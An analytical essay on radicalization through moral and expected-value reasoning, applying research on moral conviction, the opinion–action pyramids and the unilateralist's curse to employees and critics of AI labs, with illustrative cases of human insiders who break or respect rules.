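# Radicalization through abstract moral reasoning, and what it means for the culture of AI labs

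## What counts as radicalization, and what does not

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to support or carry out serious rule-breaking for a cause. Social scientists have studied it mostly in terrorist movements, where the cause is usually religious, national or political. People can also be radicalized through abstract moral reasoning, which is less familiar. Someone accepts a theory of what makes acts right, comes to believe that the stakes are enormous, and concludes that the usual rules against deceit, theft or killing no longer apply. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have a particular reason to understand this kind of radicalization, because many of their employees and many of their opponents think the technology could end human life.

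If the authorities are right, a 2026 case shows this route at its most violent. They allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, at about 4 a.m. on April 10, setting a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, Fortune (2026) reported. According to the federal complaint, he had written about "our impending extinction". Police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document headed "Your Last Warning", according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home*. He had not been convicted when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covered the case in July. A judge had just set a date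 for the preliminary hearing, and details about his mental health had come out in court.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit his job and wrote publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone within a decade. His post drew 156 million views, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). A colleague who still works at Anthropic agreed with him, as Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Much the same belief has accompanied an alleged firebombing, a resignation and a decision to stay at work, so an observer cannot predict from the belief alone which of these to expect.

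### Radical opinion and radical action

*What is Radicalization?* (ProSocial World, 2023) defines radicalization broadly, as any change in beliefs, feelings or actions toward more support for one side in a conflict between groups. By that standard, a person who starts giving money to a lawful campaign has radicalized a little. A narrower definition requires serious rule-breaking and so excludes the donor. Rule-breaking (or norm-breaking) here means breaking a law, a duty or a widely shared moral rule. It ranges from leaking and lying to sabotage and violence. Nearly all the research concerns the violent end of that range, so applying it to leaks and lies in an office takes some extrapolation.

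In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) separate opinion from action by picturing each as a pyramid, with fewer people at each higher level. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who do not care about the cause. Above them are sympathizers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence for it, then justifiers, who do. At the top are people who feel a personal moral obligation to take up violence themselves. The action pyramid starts with people who do nothing, and rises through activists, who act legally, and radicals, who act illegally, to terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. A person can skip levels when moving up or down either pyramid, and can be high on one while at the bottom of the other.

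McCauley and Moskalenko proposed the model against a popular image of ideology as a conveyor belt to violence. They first support separating the two pyramids by comparing how many people hold radical opinions with how many act on them. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and in Britain called suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam often or sometimes justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds of people had taken part in jihadist violence. The often-repeated figure that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them comes from this comparison.

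The figure is a rough estimate that compares a poll projection with an approximate count of offenders. Nobody followed 50,000 people over time to see who acted. Later authors who write that fewer than 1% of radicals turn violent are often repeating McCauley and Moskalenko's estimate, not adding new evidence. Even if the true share were several times higher, nearly everyone who endorses political violence would still do nothing violent.

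People also take radical action without holding the matching opinion. They join militant groups out of love for a friend or relative already in the group, for status, for revenge, or by drifting from small favors to larger ones, and some pick up the ideology afterwards. McCauley and Moskalenko also describe a study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King that compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. The terrorists had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have studied at a university, held a job and taken part in political protest. The groups are small, but the result does not suggest that people who think harder about a doctrine are more likely to kill for it.

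McCauley and Moskalenko concede that lone attackers fit the model less well, because they go from opinion to action without a group. They tentatively describe two types. Some lone attackers are isolated people with a grievance and often with mental health problems, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Others are socially connected, even idealistic, and sympathize so strongly with victims that they feel bound to act. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who began to act after holding his stillborn granddaughter and twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. The second type is more troubling for any organization that recruits people because they care about the world, though McCauley and Moskalenko think it may be rare.

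### What the pooled studies found

Criminologists have tried to measure which traits go with radical opinion and which go with radical action. In the largest effort so far, *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) pooled 127 studies containing 206 samples from democratic countries. They sorted outcomes into attitudes (supporting or justifying violence), intentions (willingness to take part) and behavior (actual involvement). Wolfowicz and colleagues (2022), in a separate review of media effects, classed willingness as opinion because a willing person has not yet acted, and kept the behavioral label for people who had actually been involved.

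The results are correlations, written *r*. A correlation of 0 means two things have no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means they have a perfect one. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation the two have in common.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −.07 | −.03 (n.s.) | −.04 (n.s.) |
| Unemployment | .05 | .06 (n.s.) | .19 |
| Being male | .10 | .10 | .39 |
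| Anger | .14 | .40 | .20 (n.s.) |
| Deviant or radical peers | .17 | – | .30 |
| Low self-control | .25 | – | .28 |
| Criminal history | .29 | – | .35 |
| Thrill-seeking | .31 | – | .19 |
| Moral neutralization (excuses for deviant acts) | .32 | .36 | – |
| Belief that a powerful outside group threatens one's own group's survival | .35 | .26 | – |
| Radical attitudes | – | .48 | .30 |

*Pooled correlations from Wolfowicz and colleagues. "n.s." marks an estimate that chance could explain; a dash marks a pairing without a pooled estimate.*

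Poverty and poor schooling are barely correlated with radicalization, though popular accounts often blame them. Ordinary risk factors for crime have much stronger correlations, and previous imprisonment has the largest correlation with behavior (.63), though that figure rests on only two estimates. Intentions, by contrast, correlate most strongly with identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group (.52), and obsessive passion, a commitment that consumes a person's life or identity (.50).

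Radical attitudes share about 23% of their variation with intentions and about 9% with behavior. An earlier meta-analysis by the same group, *A Field-Wide Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Putative Risk and Protective Factors* (2020), drew on 57 publications and ranked radical attitudes as the strongest correlate of both intentions and behavior. The later analysis included more studies, and several other factors ranked higher. Opinion is therefore one influence on behavior among many, and its rank depends on which studies are included.

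The pooled correlation of .30 is compatible with the claim that 99% of radicals never act. If 50,000 of a million adults justified violence, and 500 of those 50,000 and no one else committed it, radical opinion would be necessary for violence, yet 99% of those who held it would never act. The correlation across the million, with both things scored yes or no, would be only about .10. The pooled figure is higher probably because many of the samples measured self-reported violence short of terrorism, which is much more common. With acts this rare, a screening program that looked for radical opinions would flag about a hundred harmless people for each dangerous one, even in the best case.

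Of the 206 samples behind these numbers, 186 measured people at a single moment, so the correlations do not show what causes what. Results for the same factor often differed widely between studies. The research also provides little direct evidence about professionals in technology companies, few of whom have a prison record. The roughly 100 factors in the 2021 review do not include a person's moral theory. The closest match to a fear of extinction is the belief that a powerful outside group threatens one's own group's survival. People who hold that belief are moderately more likely to approve of violence, but the review does not estimate whether they are also more likely to commit it.

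### Three ideas and the people who use them

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes, so a lie is wrong only if it leaves the world worse than honesty would have. Most people care about outcomes but also think that promises, rights and duties limit what anyone may do for the sake of a good result. Consequentialists usually defend ordinary honesty too, since liars tend to get caught and trust is slow to rebuild. But this defense depends on a prediction about consequences, and a person can come to believe that the prediction is wrong in some special case.

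Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $1,000 has an expected value of $10. By the same arithmetic, an action that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, about 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive, and far more if future generations count. Philosophers disagree about whether a tiny chance of saving everyone is worth as much as the certain rescue of 8,000 people, and expected-value arguments for breaking rules depend heavily on the answer.

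An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and, more recently, advanced AI. Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026) recounts that in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of top American AI companies, signed a statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Fear of extinction is therefore not enough to show that someone has been radicalized, since the industry's own chief executives have expressed it.

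"AI lab" usually means a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Two movements have shaped how people in and around the labs talk about risk, and belonging to either is not a sign of radicalization. The rationalist community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and is very concerned about the dangers of AI. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and they work on global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk. The two movements overlap, and some of the labs' staff and harshest critics come from them.

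### Telling dissent from radicalization

People also break rules in ways that democratic societies tolerate or even honor. Conscientious refusal means declining to take part in something one believes is wrong, as when an engineer will not work on a weapons contract. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy. In whistleblowing, an insider reports wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, and may breach a duty of confidentiality by doing so. If "radicalization" covered these acts, managers could use the word against anyone who raised an objection.

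To separate such dissent from radicalized action, it helps to ask whether the act is open and proportionate, whether the actor accepts accountability, and whether the actor tried lawful channels first. These questions draw a good deal on the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes civil disobedience as public and nonviolent, and as normally a last resort for people willing to face the legal consequences.

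Openness comes first because secrecy prevents others from finding mistakes in the actor's reasoning. A whistleblower can be open without going public, since an anonymous report to a regulator still puts the matter before someone with the power to check it. Accountability means being ready to explain the act and have others judge it. It does not require whistleblowers to accept retaliation, and the law protects some of them from it.

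Proportionality is the hardest of the four to apply here. Almost any harm looks small beside the end of humanity, so someone who believes that is at stake, and weighs an act against their own estimate of the stakes, will nearly always find it proportionate. A better measure is how much damage the act would do if the actor were mistaken, and whether anyone could undo it. The question about lawful channels also has a weakness, because the person in charge of the channel may be the one doing wrong, or there may be no time to use it. An actor who skips the channels for such a reason should be able to state it.

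Passing or failing the four tests does not show whether someone is right about the danger. The tests also apply only to acts. An employee who argues over lunch that sabotage would be justified is fairly high on the opinion pyramid, but has not yet done anything the tests apply to.

### Three invented cases

An engineer at an AI lab believes that her company is training a new model without adequate monitoring. She raises it with her manager and then with the company's safety committee, but neither changes the plan. She resigns and publishes an essay under her own name, explaining her fears without disclosing confidential material. She has staked her reputation on her claims, and the company can answer her in public if she is mistaken. Her opinions about AI may be as extreme as anyone's, but on the action pyramid she is an activist, and she has broken no rule. If she had attached internal documents,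 she would have breached a duty, and our judgment of her would depend on what they revealed, to whom, and whether a narrower disclosure would have been enough.

A second engineer at the same lab shares her fears. He becomes convinced that the company will soon remove the safety training from its best model, and one night he copies the model files to a private drive to "keep them safe". The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's controls. He asks nobody first, tells nobody afterward and has no plan to answer for it. He may be entirely sincere, but he fails every test. If he is wrong, he has created a second place from which a criminal or a foreign government could steal the model, and no one can be sure of recalling a copy once it has spread. Confessing to the security team the next morning would end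 the secrecy and restore some accountability, but the model would still have been exposed for hours. Security staff call the general problem insider risk, the chance that someone with authorized access will harm the organization or others.

The same lab employs a manager who oversees safety testing before release. In one evaluation, the new model gives dangerous help with a task it should refuse. She leaves the result out of her report to the release committee because a delay would let a competitor she considers reckless get ahead, and she thinks the world is safer if her own company leads. She takes no files and may break no law, but she too fails all four tests. She has deceived the people responsible for the decision and exposed the public to a risk that nobody else had the chance to weigh. The committee was the lawful channel, and she made it useless by withholding the fact it needed.

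Researchers call conduct like the manager's unethical pro-organizational behavior, which means wrongdoing meant to benefit one's employer. The engineer with the private drive acted against the company and she acted on its behalf, but both could argue that the stakes are too high to leave the decision to the usual process. Her conduct counts as radicalization if she hid the result for the sake of humanity's future, but as ordinary misconduct if she did it to protect her bonus. She is much less likely than the engineer to attract attention, because a missing copy of the model would set off an investigation, while other people would see only that her product shipped on time.

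## Moral conviction: what changes when a question becomes one of right and wrong

The engineer with the private drive and the manager who hid a test result might both have called what they did a moral duty. Psychologists use the term *moral conviction* for an attitude that a person holds as a matter of right and wrong. They have studied how people with such attitudes behave, mostly through surveys on political questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Much of this research comes from Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her collaborators.

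### What counts as a moral conviction

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways of holding an opinion. A preference is a matter of taste, and people readily tolerate others who do not share it. A convention is a rule that people follow because their group or an authority has settled on it. Americans think it wrong to drive on the left at home, but they don't object to the British doing it. A moral conviction feels to the person holding it like a fact about the world, true everywhere and regardless of what any authority has decided.

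The same opinion can be a preference, a convention or a moral conviction. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* uses the legalization of marijuana as an example. One person supports it because they like using the drug, another because many states now allow it, and a third because they see it as a matter of right and wrong. All three would vote the same way, but only the third has a moral conviction.

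People can hold an opinion strongly without seeing it as a moral one. An engineer may be certain that her team chose the wrong programming language, and care a great deal about it, without thinking that anyone acted immorally. Skitka and colleagues therefore measure moral conviction separately from certainty and importance. They ask people how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", usually on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". The researchers do not decide beforehand which topics are moral, because people differ on which issues they see that way. The drawback is that this method relies on people to know and report their own motives. It also does not measure whether their views are right.

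Religious duty can look like moral conviction from outside, but it depends on authority and moral conviction does not. According to *Moral and religious convictions*, people who call a political position religious usually mean that it follows from scripture or their faith's leaders, while people who call it moral mean that they would hold it whatever authorities or peers said.

Sacred values are a narrower category than moral convictions. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) describes them as values that people treat as non-negotiable and refuse to weigh against practical benefits. Moral conviction is a matter of degree, so a person can score four out of five and still accept a deal that someone with a sacred value would refuse. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical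 peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians. Among participants who regarded the disputed issue as sacred, adding money to an offer increased support for violent opposition to it, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced that support.

### What people with strong convictions do differently

Across 21 political issues, stronger moral conviction went with a stronger belief that one's position was objectively true (*r* = .50) and that it applied to everyone (*r* = .44). In economic games adapted to represent political compromises, players with moral convictions made more aggressive demands and conceded less to someone who disagreed with them. People with moral convictions may bargain so little because they regard their position as a fact, and few people would compromise over a fact. In other laboratory studies, they sat farther away from someone who disagreed with them.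 All of these findings are correlational, because the researchers compared people who already had moral convictions with people who did not.

Moral conviction is also associated with political activity. Skitka and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 39,085 cases in which people with stronger convictions voted and campaigned more, and this was equally true on the left and the right. For protest, *Social movements and collective behavior* reports a pooled correlation of .36 between taking part and a sense of moral conviction or obligation, based on 36 studies with 24,708 participants, so the two share about 13% of their variance.

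Three studies examined university disputes, including a strike by graduate assistants and a drive to unionize faculty. In all three, a feeling of obligation explained the link between people's moral convictions and their intention to act, but the belief that action would make a difference did not. If the same holds elsewhere, showing a committed person that a protest will probably fail may do little to discourage them.

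In one experiment on authority, people read about a legal decision that matched their moral convictions, violated them or had nothing to do with them. The experimenters then handed out a questionnaire with a pen and asked for both back. People who had read a decision that violated their convictions were more likely to steal the pen than people who had read one that matched them. The theft was minor, but it was unrelated to the court case, so the decision seems to have weakened respect for rules in general.

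Another experiment tested how much a fair trial matters to people who are sure of the right outcome. Participants read about a defendant who had died. Some believed he was guilty, some believed he was innocent, and some could not tell. Half learned that vigilantes had killed him before his trial, and half that the state had executed him after a fair one. Participants who were sure of his guilt thought his death equally fair in both cases, and those who were sure of his innocence thought it equally unfair. Only those who could not tell considered how he had died when judging fairness. Skitka and colleagues conclude from this and related studies that people will tolerate nearly any means, including lying and violence, that brings about the outcome they regard as moral.

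That conclusion concerns tolerating an act, so it belongs on McCauley and Moskalenko's opinion pyramid. The evidence connecting moral conviction to actual violence is weaker. Decety and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 million tweets from the 2015 protests against police brutality in Baltimore, where arrests in a given hour rose with the number of moralized tweets in the hours before. Moral language may have inflamed the crowds, but tension that day could also have produced both the tweets and the arrests. Decety and colleagues also describe a brain-scanning study that measured opinions about violence rather than violent behavior. College students rated photographs of violent protests, and the more active their brain regions that register reward, the more appropriate they found violence on behalf of causes they supported.

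Even the experiments don't isolate the effect of moral conviction. In the pen study, the researchers chose which verdict people read, but the participants already had their convictions. People who moralize an issue may also differ from others in temperament or in how much the issue affects them. To separate the effect of moral conviction from these differences, researchers would have to change how strongly people moralize an issue.

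### Arguments that raise or lower conviction

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues came close to doing so in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (2022), which reports three online experiments with American adults. They wanted to know whether moral arguments have side effects on the people they persuade. The first experiment was about technology police use to monitor crime, and the other two were about algorithms companies use to choose whom to hire.

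Participants in the first two experiments read a neutral description of the technology and reported their attitudes. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. A control group reread the neutral description, and the others read either moral arguments against the technology (that it was harmful, unfair or a violation of liberty) or practical ones (that it was expensive and inefficient). The third experiment measured attitudes only after participants had read the messages.

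| | Study 1: crime surveillance | Study 2: hiring algorithm | Study 3: hiring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,151 | 1,590 | 1,015 |
| Support, after moral arguments | −0.44 (harm), −0.42 (liberty) | −0.44 | −0.78 |
| Support, after practical arguments | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.67 |
| Moral conviction, after moral arguments | 0.24 (harm), 0.16 (liberty) | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Moral conviction, after practical arguments | −0.10 (n.s.) | −0.15 | −0.20 |

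*Differences from the control group in standard deviations (Cohen's* d*), from Kodapanakkal and colleagues. "n.s." marks a difference that chance could explain.*

Moral and practical arguments turned people against the technology to a similar degree, but the moral arguments also made people see the issue as more of a moral one. The effect size was 0.55, which means the average reader of the moral message felt more moral conviction than about 71% of the control group. The practical arguments lowered moral conviction, though by much less. In the third study, they also made people more certain of their opinions, which supports Skitka's view that certainty and moral conviction are separate.

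Only the third study measured willingness to compromise, and its results were mixed. Participants imagined two candidates for mayor who both shared their view of the algorithm, one willing to negotiate over it and one not. Those who had read moral arguments supported the uncompromising candidate more than the control group did (*d* = 0.22), but support for the negotiator barely differed between groups. Results were similarly mixed for questions about working for a compromising or an uncompromising manager.

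Participants also played a game for real money. Each was told that the other player held the opposite view, and chose one of six policies ranging from full use of the algorithm to none. The players reached a deal only if both chose the same policy. People who had read moral arguments offered the other player less than the control group did (*d* = −0.16). People who had read practical arguments offered about the same as the control group, so lowering moral conviction did not make people more generous. These results suggest that an organization should have modest expectations of practical language as a safeguard, which a later section discusses.

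The experiments show that moral arguments can raise moral conviction and slightly reduce compromise. The rise in conviction may not have caused the drop in compromise, since the same message could have produced each separately. The original prediction in the first study was that arguments would work best on people who already held the matching moral values. After that prediction failed, the study's main analyses were exploratory, but the later studies repeated the main pattern with predictions registered in advance. Every message opposed the technology, so the experiments did not test the effect of a moral argument for building something.

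Moral arguments made people angrier and more disgusted. Disgust was associated with moral conviction in both studies that measured it, and anger was in one, but fear was not. Skitka and colleagues likewise report that strong emotions predict a rise in moral conviction more reliably than beliefs about harm do. Fear of a hiring algorithm is very different from fear of extinction, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a person could think AI extremely dangerous for years without seeing it as a moral issue, until something makes them angry at the people responsible.

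### Moral opposition to AI

Most research on moral conviction predates the current arguments about AI. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues studied moral conviction about AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, using a news analysis, surveys and a behavioral follow-up. They found that moral language in American headlines from 2018 to 2024 was about as common in coverage of AI as in coverage of vaccines and genetically modified food. The language surged after the release of ChatGPT and of the image generator DALL-E.

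Headlines reflect what editors publish, so the researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about particular uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed it outright. Most of these opponents would still object if the benefits grew and the risks shrank, which the researchers call consequence insensitivity. Most also objected to a little of the use as much as to a lot (quantity insensitivity) and believed the use would be wrong in any society (universalism).

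These are majorities of opponents only, and opponents were a minority of respondents, at 44% for the least popular use of AI and 6% for the most accepted. If just over half of the opponents of the least popular use were unwilling to change their minds, they would make up about 22% of all respondents. People who moralized one use also tended to moralize the others, which suggests they were expressing a general attitude to the technology. When asked for their reasons, they typically gave practical ones.

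The researchers gave some of the same people a task 75 and 573 days later on which using AI would have helped them. Use of AI was 42% lower for each standard deviation higher a person had scored on moralization. This is better evidence than a survey taken at a single moment, because moralization was measured first and predicted that people would give up an advantage, but it is still a correlation. A person who distrusts technology companies, or has never learned to use a chatbot, might both moralize AI and avoid it.

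Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who worked on the studies, draws a stronger conclusion in the summary of his talk for Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026). He argues that moralization makes people ignore evidence and treat an empirical question as settled. The surveys only partly support this. Respondents said they would not change their minds in a hypothetical case, and some may not have believed that an AI system could have large benefits and few risks. People may respond differently to actual experience. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, which surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, reports that people who had tried a use were more accepting of it and thought better of its moral qualities. However, they may have tried it because they already viewed it more favorably.

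Continuing to oppose something as its benefits grow is also not always a mistake. Most people would oppose a trade in human organs taken by force, however large the profits. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that a principled stand against AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what is known about the technology. The answer surely differs between uses. Whether an AI tutor helps children learn is mainly a question of fact, but whether a company may secretly record its employees' conversations to train a model is a moral question that better data on the model's accuracy would not answer.

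### Conviction as a protection

The independence from authority that led some participants to steal a pen can also help people resist a bad order. Skitka and colleagues open their review with Greta Thunberg, who began a solitary school strike outside the Swedish parliament in 2018 because she considered it her moral responsibility. By March 2019, an estimated 1.6 million students in 124 countries had joined a walkout. The strikers broke attendance rules, but openly and without violence.

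People with strong moral convictions are also less likely to give in to a majority, even when they have to disagree in public. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka found such resistance among opponents of torture. Most people conform, either because they fear ridicule or because they assume that the group knows better. Neither motive has much hold on someone who is sure that the group is doing wrong, which makes that person valuable in a meeting where everyone else has agreed to ignore a safety problem. (When the whole group shares the conviction, as a later section explains, the effect can be the opposite.)

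Skitka and colleagues also reinterpret Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many volunteers followed instructions to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Milgram concluded that few people can resist an authority who asks them to violate basic moral standards. But he did not ask the volunteers whether they saw the situation as a moral one. Some may have seen it as a scientific procedure with rules to follow. Employees at a company could similarly treat a safety test as paperwork, in which case the danger would come from too little moral conviction.

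Evidence about reporting wrongdoing is less direct. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (2013), Waytz, Dungan and Young asked participants to write about the importance of either fairness or loyalty. Those who wrote about fairness were then more willing to report unethical behavior. The experiments varied which value people had in mind, not how strongly they held it. An employee with a strong moral conviction about loyalty might well stay quiet.

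Moral conviction can also affect how accurately people judge whether anything is wrong. Decety and colleagues describe seven experiments in France, with 3,570 participants, on how people evaluate research about discrimination in academic hiring. People more committed to gender equality found studies that reported discrimination more convincing. They were also more likely to infer discrimination against women when the evidence contradicted it. An employee with strong convictions about safety may likewise take a real warning seriously sooner than colleagues, but also be more likely to see a cover-up where there is none. An organization that wants to hear such warnings has to expect some false alarms and have someone check them.

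### A researcher who refuses

Suppose an AI lab asks a researcher to train a model to identify protesters in street camera footage for a government client. She tells her manager she won't do it because it is wrong. On Skitka's moral conviction scale, she would choose "very much".

The manager first offers her a bonus. This is unlikely to work, and experiments by Ginges, Atran and colleagues suggest it may offend her. People also accept financial losses for their strong moral convictions. *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions in Predicting Attitudes* (Bastian, Zhang and Moffat, 2015) mentions shoppers who paid more for goods because of their convictions about Walmart's business practices. The manager then points out that the rest of the team has agreed to the project and that the legal department has approved it. She does not change her mind, and she has started eating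 lunch with people outside the team.

She shows nearly everything that researchers associate with moral conviction, yet she has not been radicalized. She is refusing openly, on grounds of conscience, and her refusal would do little harm to anyone if she is mistaken. A manager who treated her inflexibility as a warning sign would be punishing the trait that might lead her to report a falsified test.

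Her refusal could rest on either of two convictions, which the survey question does not distinguish. She may believe that she must not build this system, in which case declining satisfies her conscience. Or she may believe that it must not be built by anyone, and then her refusal has achieved nothing if a colleague takes over. The vigilante experiment is most relevant to the second belief, because it concerned people who were sure which outcome was right and stopped caring how it came about. If she later secretly corrupted the training data, her score on the scale might be the same as on the day she refused. As with radical opinions generally, though, the belief alone is no reason to suspect her of planning sabotage.

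The manager would learn more by asking what could change her mind. Suppose she says the system will misidentify innocent people. He might get the error rate reduced, find that she still refuses, and decide that she was arguing in bad faith. But the surveys on AI found that moral opponents often give practical reasons, and she may have offered the one she thought he would listen to. If her real objection is to helping a government track people who protest, a more accurate system would make the project worse in her view.

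## The argument that enormous stakes permit breaking ordinary rules

The researcher who refused to help identify protesters did not need a theory to know that she objected. Other people reach a moral conclusion by argument, and a few have argued their way from fear of a catastrophe to a right to lie, steal or kill. The argument usually has this shape:

1. A catastrophe such as human extinction is likely.
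2. It would be so terrible that ordinary harms hardly count beside it.
3. This particular act would make it less likely.
4. Only outcomes decide whether an act is right.
5. So I may do it, and perhaps I must.

An argument that breaking a rule is permitted easily becomes an argument that it is required. Under standard consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best expected outcome, and any act with a worse expected outcome is wrong. Someone who accepts the whole argument therefore feels a personal duty to act, which puts them at the top of McCauley and Moskalenko's opinion pyramid.

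The conclusion does not quite follow even if all four premises are true. An act can make a catastrophe less likely and still be worse than something else the same person could have done. The engineer who copied his company's model to a private drive compared this with doing nothing. He should have compared it with going to a regulator, or with resigning and speaking in public, both of which are harder to do effectively while under investigation for theft.

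### How likely, and how bad

Many people who know AI well take the danger seriously. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more certain in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A review in Lawfare calls their thesis unproven and dependent on three open questions.

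The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* counts five premises in the book. Three are explicit: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely pursue a goal that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The other two are implicit, and the reviewer thinks the book barely argues for them. A reader who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 59% sure of all five.

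The argument for sabotaging an AI company depends on many steps. The danger must be close, the company must contribute to it, the sabotage must work, the company must be unable to undo the damage by restoring a backup, and no lawful action can work as well. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35% (0.9^10), so a person can be nearly certain of every step and still probably be wrong about the conclusion.

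The multiplication works only if each 90% is the chance that a step holds given that all the earlier ones do. If the figures describe each step on its own, the chance that all ten hold could be anywhere from zero to 90%, depending on how the steps are related. People can also abuse the method by splitting a claim they dislike into many steps and giving each a low probability, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. And a conclusion may be true even if one argument for it fails.

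A low chance of being right does not by itself refute the argument for sabotage. If the act did no harm in the 65% of cases where the reasoning is wrong, a 35% chance of saving the world would be well worth taking. But theft, arson and fraud do harm in those cases too, and they may make the catastrophe the actor fears more likely.

If someone treats extinction as practically infinitely bad, even a minute probability of preventing it seems to justify anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates this with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead offers to use magic to repay Pascal many times what is in his wallet. Pascal does not believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Some philosophers respond by capping how much value any outcome can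 have, and others by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, but both remedies have odd consequences.

Bostrom's story is about minute probabilities, so it gives no reason to dismiss a 5% risk of extinction from AI. It is more relevant to the chance that one person can reduce that risk. An employee might think her sabotage has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity and still calculate an enormous expected value by counting everyone who might live in the next million years. That value comes almost entirely from her assumptions about the distant future, rather than from anything she knows about the sabotage.

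### Whether the act lowers the danger

Suppose an act has a probability *p* of lowering the risk of catastrophe by some amount, and a probability *q* of raising it by the same amount. Call the amount *d* and the number of lives at stake *V*. The expected number of lives saved is then

(*p* − *q*) × *d* × *V*.

With eight billion lives at stake and a change in risk of one percentage point, *d* × *V* is 80 million. If *p* is 30% and *q* is 25%, the act saves four million lives in expectation. If the two are the other way round, it costs four million. Raising the stakes makes the result larger in both cases but never changes its sign, which depends only on whether *p* is greater than *q*. (Ordinary harms, such as injury to a bystander, come off the total as well, but enormous stakes swamp them.)

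Nobody can reliably tell a 30% chance from a 25% chance on a question like this. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of forecasts that turn out right or wrong, but no one has a record of forecasting how sabotage affects the chance of extinction. Such acts could also backfire. A firebombing may win sympathy for the target and discredit lawful campaigners. The manager who hid a test result to stay ahead of a reckless competitor may have released the more dangerous product herself.

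Yudkowsky is one of the people most convinced of the first premise, that catastrophe is coming, but he rejects the third. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published in April 2026, within days of the attack on Sam Altman's home, he argues that extralegal violence would not work because stopping one company, one researcher or one country's data center would leave the overall course of AI development unchanged. He wants an international treaty to restrict the specialized hardware that the most capable systems need. He accepts that a treaty ultimately rests on force, as taxation does, but he distinguishes the lawful and predictable force of a state from other violence.

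People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to get less than they expected, even if no single estimate is biased. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes this problem, which is known as the optimizer's curse. If ten plans would all achieve nothing, a planner's estimates of their value will scatter around zero, and the best of the ten will look, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations better than doing nothing. Someone who has spent months considering drastic plans and has settled on the most promising should expect it to be worse than it looks.

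### When any one of many people can act

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one of them has to overestimate its value. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

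Suppose ten employees, none of them malicious or even especially careless, could each leak the recipe for a dangerous pathogen. The leak would do harm, but each employee has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is about 35%, so the chance that at least one leaks the recipe is about 65%.

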